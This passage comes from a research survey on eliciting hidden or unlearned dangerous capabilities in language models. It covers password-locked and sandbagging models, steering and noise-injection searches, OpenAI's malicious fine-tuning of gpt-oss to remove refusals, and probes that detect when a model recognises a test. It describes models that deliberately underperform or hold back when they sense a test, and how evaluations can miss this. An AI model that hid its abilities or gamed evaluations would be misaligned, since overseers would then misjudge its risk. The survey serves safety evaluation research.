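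| Che and colleagues, 65 models from eight unlearning methods | Changing activations and pruning weights generally recovered less than fine-tuning | More than 30 points recovered from every model that remained usable | Fine-tuning |
| *Beyond Forgetting*, RAd and RAb models | Logit lens recovered nothing from RAd and some knowledge from RAb | Full recovery from a few relevant examples | Fine-tuning |
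| Reisizadeh and colleagues, models unlearned with existing methods | Trained decoders recovered forgotten answers from middle layers | Much of the knowledge recovered in 75 steps | Both detected it |
| *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, edited models | Probe score of 1.000 | Secret restored in one to three steps, by training on the secret | Probe, because the training could have taught the secret |
| Wei and colleagues, Evo 2, effects of mutations | Correlation of 0.159, with labelled examples | Correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, without labels | About equal |
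| Wei and colleagues, Evo 2, virulence | Correlation of up to 0.46 | Probe's best result rose by 5% | Probe, since fine-tuning added little |

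## Testing when no training data for the hazard exists

Fine-tuning recovered the most knowledge from unlearned models when researchers trained them on text or questions about the missing subject. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability may be unable to get such data. Governments keep some of it secret, and some would be too dangerous to collect, because several hundred correct worked examples would themselves be a hazard. If nobody has ever completed the task, no examples exist. And if a model could do a task better than any person, no expert could write a demonstration that reaches the model's limit.

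An evaluator with no training data for the hazard usually still has other resources, such as questions without answers, or someone who can recognise a success that nobody could produce, as a mathematician can check a proof they would never have found. An evaluator who can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one cannot score the model, however it was trained.

### What a few good demonstrations achieve

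Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested when fine-tuning is enough to reveal hidden capabilities by varying the data available for unlocking a password-locked model. For each task, they used 40% of the problems to lock the model, 30% to unlock it, 20% for the final test and 10% to train the weak model that the locked one imitated. The table shows the results with good demonstrations.

| Task | Problems | Source of the demonstrations | Result without the password |
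|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations written by GPT-4 | Well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU) | 15,439 | Answer key | Close to the score with the password |

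On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and using 512 was not much better than using four. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

The locked model's shortfall in explaining mistakes probably came from the demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to build the strong model for that task, and it performed better than any model could by imitating the reference explanations. When they trained the locked model on the strong model's answers, the locked model came very close to the score it got with the password. Training on good demonstrations can therefore understate an ability if the model can't imitate them well.

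Something other than a password can serve as the lock. In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly when they were in Spanish with a different notation. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, although it had never seen one before.

A lock may be harder to remove if the model learned it together with the skill it hides. The researchers also trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply simple functions to short strings of numbers. Some learned the skill first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. A real model that has hidden an ability since its original training might be more like the second group.

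### Training on a related harmless subject

An evaluator without hazardous examples can train the model on a related harmless subject and hope that the improvement carries over. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and measuring the effect on others. In mathematics, training on one category of problem, or one level of difficulty, completely unlocked the rest. In general knowledge, transfer was usually good but varied by subject. Training also carried over between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both.

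The transfer persisted even when each domain had its own password, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a single shared lock. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because the separate locks worked less well. Models with separate locks scored higher without the password and lower with it, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart.

In all of these tests, the demonstrations came from a domain where the model was underperforming. In the auditing game, training on reasoning puzzles failed to unlock the sandbagger Oak, which was not underperforming on those puzzles. The 2024 study came close to testing a case like Oak's by leaving one category out of the locking. But the model underperformed in that category anyway, and demonstrations from it unlocked the model no more easily than usual.

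An evaluator can partly check whether the method could have worked by looking at the score on the harmless subject. If training on that subject barely raises the score, there was probably no hidden ability there to unlock, and an unchanged score on the hazard test is weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The auditing method that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters exposed planted behaviours using loosely related examples, which suggests such examples can be enough, but those behaviours were habits rather than skills.

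Transfer is less dependable when the model needs more training and isn't hiding an ability. Kordi et al. (2026) ranked the examples in six datasets by difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models and a statistical method from educational testing. They found that training on either easy or hard examples could not consistently improve results across the whole range of difficulty. Transfer is easier in locked models because they already have the full ability and only have to stop suppressing it. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing can't tell which result applies.

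### Tasks that can be checked automatically

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues gave the model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. In expert iteration, their simplest method, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. On programming and on explaining mistakes, this method and a similar one based on comparing pairs of answers recovered most of the hidden performance.

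Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model started out too weak. Suppose the model solves 3% of the problems. About 19 of the 640 attempts will be correct, and the other 45 places in the training set go to wrong answers chosen at random. Training can still make progress, because 30% of the answers in the training set are correct, compared with 3% of all attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting any correct answer in the round is below half. In the study, reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model, and made no progress with models that produced random text.

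Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their setup probably makes the method look more effective than it is. They had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so its answers were at least attempts at a good answer, which a real model hiding an ability might never make.

The quality of the check also matters. When the researchers replaced a test of whether code ran correctly with a rating from another language model, GPT-3.5, training went faster at first, but the results eventually got worse because the highest-rated code wasn't always correct. An evaluator of a hazardous skill would have a worse version of this problem. The usual solution is to reward success on harmless tasks that a program can check and that seem to need the same skill, and OpenAI used reward-based fine-tuning when it tested its open-weight models for misuse. But if the harmless tasks leave out a step that the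 hazardous one requires, the model doesn't practice that step and the score doesn't measure it.

### Demonstrations from a weaker model

Even when nobody can demonstrate a task well, an older or smaller model may be able to do it badly. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weaker Llama 7B. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. They probably surpassed Llama 7B because a capable model cannot easily copy all of a weaker model's mistakes.

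According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic used this approach in its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier version to elicit its abilities in weapons-related science and hacking. They say their result weakens the conclusions such an evaluation can support, because the method may bring a model's performance closer to its predecessor's.

They also checked whether a model's score rose above its final level partway through training, before the model had learned to copy the mistakes. This happened only in mathematics, and only slightly, so stopping training early does little to help.

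When the researchers briefly trained a locked model to imitate a few mediocre answers and then switched to rewards, it often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with rewards alone, because the imitation gave it enough early successes to reinforce. This is probably the best available option when someone can recognise good answers but can't write them. The imitation stage needs careful timing, because the best results came from ending it earlier than a tester would choose based on the test scores.

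### Labels the model produces itself

If the evaluator has questions but no answers, the model may be able to supply them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method that labels a set of claims as true or false without any outside answers. It looks for the set of labels *D* that gives the highest value of

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

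*P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each claim's label when shown all the other claims and their labels. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same addition problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without *I*(*D*), labelling every claim true could get a high score. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or corrects one at a time.

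The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model fine-tuned on labels from other sources.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging claims that reflect common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
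| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant because people are bad at it. Five human annotators averaged about 60%, so their labels would have understated what the model could do. Wen and colleagues also used the method at a larger scale to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained on professional human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

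The method only finds distinctions that the model already makes readily. To demonstrate this, the researchers asked the model to pick the better of two poems and secretly counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance. Anthropic also notes that the method doesn't work with long inputs, which rules out most realistic agentic tasks, and that people still have to specify the task.

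The pretrained models in these experiments had no reason to hide anything, but a model being tested for dangerous abilities might. A sandbagging model computes its probabilities the same way as its other outputs, so it could produce labels that are consistent with one another but wrong. Also, a model that recognises good answers can't necessarily produce them, so the evaluator would still have to use the labels to reward the model's own attempts.

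Earlier methods tried to find the labels in the model's activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident and opposite scores to the two statements in a contradictory pair, without being told which is true, on the theory that truth meets this condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features meet it too. In their experiments, such methods seemed to pick up whichever feature of the activations was most prominent.

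Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on an easy labelled task and then applied to a harder one. They built three kinds of difficult dataset:

- Some contained a distracting feature. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. In another, each political statement could be classified by accuracy or by political leaning.
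- Some were badly unbalanced. In a set of computer commands, for example, 99% or all of the training examples were harmless.
- One mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether a method expressed less confidence about the opinions.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. On the political statements, most methods detected the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several methods helped only sometimes. The results may also slightly overstate the performance of the fully unsupervised probes. Such a probe doesn't indicate which end of its scale means "true". The researchers chose the end that gave the better score, but an evaluator without answers would have to guess.

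A test for a new hazard is likely to face three difficulties. Most available examples will be harmless, the model may not have learned the answer, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests probably represents whether something is dangerous more prominently than whether it would work.

### Prompting a helpful-only model with tools

The evaluator can also skip training, give a helpful-only model software tools and a large budget, and let it attempt the task. This needs no demonstrations and can uncover abilities that fine-tuning on short answers would miss. Greenblatt and colleagues say the kind of fine-tuning they studied doesn't help estimate the gains from tools or from software that runs the model as an agent. For a task nobody has done, letting the model try may be the only way to see how it would go about it.

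Prompting assumes that the model is trying, and putting several worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) may not help if it isn't. In their general-knowledge experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to give poor answers even after seeing a correct one in the prompt. Few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough to recover the model's performance on that task, whereas fine-tuning usually recovered most of it. Prompting also requires a way to judge the result.

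### Searching inside the model without labels

A supervised probe for a hazardous skill needs labelled examples of that skill, so it cannot be trained when none exist. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) cites recent work arguing that supervised probing is more effective than unsupervised methods for both steering and monitoring. An evaluator without labels must therefore rely on unsupervised methods, which may be weaker.

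Vocabulary readouts need no labels, but they may miss a method that nobody has invented yet, because it may have no name. Mack points out in the online post *Deep Causal Transcoding* that training a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features, favors leaving out any feature that is never active in the training text. That could include features a model uses only when it exercises a hidden ability.

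Mack's alternative is to search for steering directions directly. The method, which he introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations at a later layer change. It then looks for the vector that

maximises ‖Δ(θ)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = *R*,

where Δ(θ) is the change at the later layer and *R* is a fixed length. The search uses no answers and no description of the behaviour it should find. The idea is that a model's important settings, such as whether to suppress an ability, have effects that persist through many layers, while most random changes fade. Random vectors of the same length usually did little more than reword the model's reply.

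In the first post, Mack ran the search on a single arithmetic prompt, using a small Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions. One of the vectors made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. Of these results, this one comes closest to finding an ability that nobody had planted. But step-by-step reasoning was already well known, and a simple prompt might have produced it.

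The later post is a better test because the model's true ability was known. Mack used the locked mathematics model from Greenblatt and colleagues, which scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. The new version of the search learned 512 vectors from eight problems. The best vector raised accuracy to 23% on 100 problems the search had not used, recovering 32% of the hidden ability. The vector can't have contained the answers to those problems, so the improvement must have come from what the model already had. However, a few good demonstrations had recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on the same task.

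The search still needed known answers, because Mack chose the best vector by scoring the candidates on 32 other problems. With so few problems, a useless vector can score well by chance. A vector with no effect would leave the model at about one correct answer in 32, but the best of 512 such vectors would typically get about five right. Measuring the final accuracy on 100 separate problems keeps this luck from inflating it, but with only 100 problems, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

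For a new hazard, the evaluator would need some questions with known answers, or would have to read the output of hundreds of steered models and recognise the dangerous one. The results also depend on the prompts, because Mack says the search tends to find the most prominent concept in them, such as the ability to do mathematics when every prompt is a mathematics problem. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, which describes a less compute-intensive version of the search, reports that it works most easily on prompts where the model could respond in either of two ways, though it can also bring out latent behaviours. A model deciding whether to try hard might face such a choice, but a long task that requires many correct steps has no single decision to reverse.

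A commenter on the first post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, raised the more basic objection that the vectors may push activations into states the model never reaches by itself. The vectors would then show what somebody could make the network do, not how it works now. Another participant replied that the search doesn't aim at any particular behaviour, so what it finds is more likely to be natural, but wanted someone to measure how often that is true. The objection is serious for a hosted model, since users can't add vectors to its activations, but it matters less for published weights. A later reviewer thought the idea sound but had rarely seen anyone use it.

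Adding random noise to the weights is simpler still because it requires no search. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) reports that noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperformed without instructions to do so. This evidence is unusual because most of the other models in these experiments hid an ability because people had directed them to. But noise did poorly in the auditing game and in the 2026 retest. An evaluator can easily try it on any test that has a score, but a score that doesn't rise is almost no evidence about whether the model is hiding an ability.

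## Why evaluators give fine-tuning results more weight

Evaluators tend to trust a model's score after fine-tuning more than anything they can read from its activations, though they have to settle for other tests when no training data for a hazard exists. The main official guidance directs developers to get the best performance they can out of a model, names fine-tuning as one way to do so, and treats activations as something evaluators may need to see, but it doesn't state a preference for fine-tuning outright. The preference is clearest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025.

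### What official guidance requires

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to comply with the AI Act. Its safety rules cover only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of sandbagging. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, software around the model and extra computing during the test.

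Signatories don't have to fine-tune just because it appears in a list of examples, but they must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could download the weights and train the model, an evaluator who only wrote better prompts would probably fall short. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, prompting a helpful-only version with tools might be enough, unless the developer is worried that the weights could be stolen.

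The Code of Practice covers internal evidence mainly in its rules on access. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, logits, written reasoning and gradients (numbers that indicate how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly). Signatories don't have to use any of these to measure a capability. Independent external evaluators are entitled to the same access, although a developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The access rules don't mention permission to train the model, but an external evaluator could argue for it because the rules on elicitation, which mention fine-tuning, also apply to external evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the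 Commission's own power to demand access to models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

American guidance is looser. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, recommends that developers maximise a model's performance by "adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". It adds that if an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, developers should allow for that difference when they interpret the result. "Other means" could include steering, which can raise a score, but is unlikely to include probing, which can't.

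METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether a model can complete harmful tasks without human help (METR, 2024). The evaluators fine-tune the model, adjust its prompts and improve its software on one set of tasks, then measure it on a separate set that isn't public. This work is sufficient if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" raise the test score. The standard applies to the result, so a team could meet it without fine-tuning if prompts and software already got the most out of the model. A developer who intends to publish the weights must also adjust the score for any fine-tuning others might do later.

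Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's 2025 revision of its safety framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

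Fine-tuning matters most when a model's score is low and its developer wants to use that score as evidence of safety.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI was in that position with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as two open-weight models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain.

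The researchers simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers relied mostly on reinforcement learning, with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

They began by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's scores on general science questions stayed about the same. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and trained it on a mix of public and internal question sets. These included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, which could therefore no longer be used as a test. The researchers made one new set by having OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and they trained gpt-oss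 to find them because early experiments had shown that it was furthest below human experts at this task.

The table gives the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
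|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | One point better | About equal to the best, Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | Below | Worse | Significantly better |

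The released version scored zero on the written answers because it refused every question. The one-point lead over o3 is within the noise, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a higher score for o3 on that test, using a slightly different version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

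Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An evaluator could get much of that gain by prompting a helpful-only model with tools. The specialist training did not bring the model up to expert level on protocols, even though the researchers had built a dataset for that purpose.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering had weakened the model. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After the same training to reduce refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had kept the full biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is a lot to infer from two models, since halving some datasets is much milder than removing a subject. They acknowledge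 as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents could produce further gains.

### A cybersecurity result with little improvement

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, up to university level, and gave it a terminal and a browser. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional challenges for the final test. To prevent cheating, they blocked websites that contained solutions.

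The training hardly helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The fine-tuned model ignored the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

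Three other methods added no more than four percentage points each: fine-tuning the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, having it choose the best of several possible next steps, and letting it retry whole challenges. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might accept that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably wouldn't.

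This is fair evidence that more training of the same kind would not have helped. But many of the failures came from poor working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Better software around the model might fix some of these. Wallace and colleagues say their own software was simple and that several earlier studies had improved results with more elaborate designs. In its model card, OpenAI says the cybersecurity results "likely represent lower bounds" on the model's ability. The cybersecurity half of the study didn't quite produce what a worst-case study should, which is an estimate that attackers are unlikely to exceed.

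### The release decision and its reviewers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests some existing open model already scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

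The comparison with other open models depended partly on timing. DeepSeek R1 was the main rival when the work began, and Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was under way. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the rivals' worst-case capabilities are higher than their scores suggest, and the release looks like more of an advance than it was.

Comparing each release only with existing models has a more serious weakness. If each new open model is allowed to beat the best existing one by two points, ten releases can add twenty points without any of them looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

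Outside experts reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) worked from an early draft, a description of the training data, transcripts from o4-mini after similar training, and a meeting with the researchers. It was asked to judge the method, not whether to publish the weights, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, though METR's breakdown adds up to eight.

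Some of the recommendations clearly improved the study. One led to the training data on faulty protocols. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. An earlier version of that test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response to one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how close either model was to the High threshold. METR also had to submit its review to OpenAI before publication, and at OpenAI's request it removed one passage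 about differences between the draft and the final paper.

### Measuring performance on the task

One reason to trust a fine-tuned score is that it measures what the model does, while a knowledge probe shows only that information can be decoded from the model. For example, OpenAI's researchers could measure how well gpt-oss found mistakes in laboratory protocols and compare its score with that of scientists who had attempted the same questions.

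The advantage is smaller than it seems, because the tests were still stand-ins for the real danger, and most were harmless by design. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no real software flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers, which is what a serious attacker would look for. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the stand-in tasks are valid and the elicitation adequate. They think many of these assumptions can't yet be well justified. Fine-tuning doesn't make a stand-in task more valid, and it can make the problem worse if the model gets better at parts of the test that real attacks don't share.

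A probe doesn't avoid this problem, because its labelled examples are stand-ins too.

### Imitating someone who has the weights

For open-weight models, probably the best reason is that people who download a model can train it, and they have already published versions of many open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes the model before release is trying what attackers will try, which probing does not do.

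Some of the published versions without refusals were made by "abliteration", which ablates the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and needs no further training. The argument from imitation therefore supports any intervention that changes what the model does, including steering, but not methods that only read activations.

The value of a fine-tuning result also depends on choosing the right attacker. OpenAI assumed an attacker who was rich and skilled but couldn't train a model from scratch. METR notes that the study didn't cover cases such as a biology company heavily retraining gpt-oss for its own research and publishing the result for others to build on. OpenAI also assembled data that a novice probably wouldn't have the expertise to assemble. The fine-tuned score probably overstates what a novice could do with the model and may understate what a state weapons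 programme could do.

The argument that fine-tuning imitates what users could do is weaker for a hosted model, because most users can only send prompts. A high score that depends on the evaluator's training could therefore delay a safe release.

### Reproducing and explaining the result

In principle, another team can repeat a fine-tuning run and get a similar score. The European Commission suggests that developers could show their results are reproducible by securely giving its AI Office their test data, code and elicitation methods. But a frontier developer's fine-tuning result may be harder to reproduce in practice than a probe. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with internal training software and some internal data. It didn't publish the fine-tuned weights, and it described the procedure only in outline to avoid helping attackers. Anyone can download gpt-oss and fine-tune it, but they couldn't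 tell from a different score whether OpenAI's was wrong. Scores can also vary a lot between runs of the same method, as they did in the 2026 retest on locked models.

A linear probe is small enough to publish, and anyone with the same model can run it. The probe's labelled examples may be too hazardous to share, but the same is true of fine-tuning data.

The main advantage of a fine-tuned score is that people outside the field can understand it. A regulator can understand "the model finds fewer errors than a good biologist" but would need a long explanation of what else might have caused a high probe reading at layer 20. The blue team in the auditing game had the same difficulty interpreting its deception probes. An understandable score can still come from a flawed test, as it did with ProtocolQA, but reviewers are more likely to notice the flaw.

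### Checks on models of known ability

Evaluators also know more about when fine-tuning works, because researchers have tried it on locked and unlearned models. It often restored knowledge that simple probes had missed, which is good evidence for preferring fine-tuning to a linear probe when testing whether a model still has the knowledge.

The evidence is weaker for using fine-tuning on a new frontier model. The test models were mostly much smaller than gpt-oss, and researchers had hidden their abilities artificially. OpenAI's cybersecurity training produced almost no gain, which could mean that gpt-oss had little hidden ability or that the training was poor. A direct test would be to train a copy of gpt-oss to hide an ability unless given a password, run the same cybersecurity training without the password, and measure how much of the ability returns. This would test the actual procedure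 on a model of the right size. A developer could test its probes the same way.

### Cost, access and the age of a result

Fine-tuning is expensive when done well. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month for the whole evaluation, including training. A probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and one pass of each through the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. Under that plan, a positive probe result is a reason to go on to fine-tuning, but a negative one is a poor reason to skip it.

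Outside evaluators usually can't train the models they assess, and the gpt-oss study included two ways around this. SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned, and METR examined the training method without running the model. Both arrangements depend on the developer making a serious effort, since an evaluator who receives a badly trained model may not be able to tell. The gpt-oss reviewers had some protection against this because they could see what data OpenAI had used and ask for more.

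Even a well-run test goes out of date as training methods improve, and a developer can't withdraw weights it has already published. Comparisons with rival models go out of date even faster. In August 2025, every version of gpt-oss failed OpenAI's simulated network tests when given no hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a developer who now justified a release by comparing it with existing open models would be using a much higher baseline than OpenAI did.

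## What internal evidence can add to a fine-tuning result

A developer that fine-tunes a model and gets a low score has to decide how far to trust that score. Adding a probe takes little compute compared with fine-tuning, and the two results together can support a different decision than the score alone. The probe's value depends mainly on whether it works on models where fine-tuning fails to bring out a hidden capability.

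### The four combinations of results

The table assumes that the internal test is a knowledge probe that has passed the usual controls.

| Fine-tuning | Probe | What the pair supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Positive | The model probably had the knowledge before training | Treat the capability as present and test the whole task |
| High score | Negative | Training may have taught the skill, or the probe missed it | Treat the capability as present for anyone who can train the model, and give the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge |
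| Low score | Positive | Training may have failed to bring out real knowledge, or the probe may be wrong | Recheck the probe, then repeat the elicitation with better examples or another method |
| Low score | Negative | The capability is probably absent, if either test works on this kind of model | Try both tests on a copy trained to hide the skill, then state a dated bound |

A low score after fine-tuning combined with a positive probe result is the hardest outcome to act on. The two results may not conflict, since a model can encode the facts and still be unable to carry out the task.

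### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of models like the one under test have some dangerous capability. Fine-tuning finds it in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false positive in 5% of those that don't, for instance because the training taught the skill. A probe flags 60% of the models that have the capability and 20% of those that don't.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability and 900 lack it. Fine-tuning misses 10 of the 100 and gives a low score to 855 of the 900, so the chance that a low-scoring model has the capability is 10 / (10 + 855), or 1.2%. The table adds the probe, on the assumption, for now, that its errors are unrelated to those of fine-tuning.

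| Fine-tuning | Probe | Models with the capability | Models without it | Chance that the capability is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 54 | 9 | 86% |
| Positive | Negative | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Negative | Positive | 6 | 171 | 3.4% |
| Negative | Negative | 4 | 684 | 0.6% |

If fine-tuning fails to find a dangerous capability, a negative probe halves the estimated risk that the model still has one, and a positive probe roughly triples it. A developer that accepts a 2% risk would pass the model on the fine-tuning result alone, but a positive probe would give it reason to do more work. For a developer that accepts 5%, neither probe result would change the decision.

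The probe changes the estimate more when the capability was likely to begin with. If the prior probability is 50%, a failed fine-tuning search reduces it to 9.5%. A negative probe result then lowers it to 5%, while a positive one raises it to 24%. For basic hazardous knowledge in a large model, 50% is probably a more realistic prior than 10%.

### When both tests miss the same models

The example assumes that the probe detects 60% of the capabilities that fine-tuning misses. An evaluator usually knows only the probe's sensitivity across all models, and it could be much lower on the models that fine-tuning misses. The next table varies how many of the 10 missed models the probe flags and keeps everything else the same.

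| Missed models that the probe flags | Chance after two negatives | Chance after a positive probe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 2 of 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| None | 1.4% | 0% |

If the probe flags 2 of the 10 dangerous models, it flags them at the same rate as models that lack the capability, so its result provides no information. If it flags none, a second negative is slightly worse than no probe, because the probe removes 171 harmless models from the group under consideration and leaves all 10 dangerous ones.

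In the auditing game, the deception probes and training on other tasks both missed the sandbagger Oak. The two tests could also err together if an evaluator takes the training examples and the probe's labels from one collection, because both would then leave out the same part of the subject. Shared judges are another possible cause. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

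Researchers could use password-locked models to measure how often fine-tuning and the probe both fail, but they would need many models. If fine-tuning unlocks 90% of them, about two in a set of 20 would stay locked, far too few to estimate how well the probe does when fine-tuning fails.

### Internal checks for test awareness

A low score deserves less trust if the model recognised the test and held back. Asking the model whether it did so is a poor check because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question suggests a test. Linear probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B in that study could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Such probes need no hazardous data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probes from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts.

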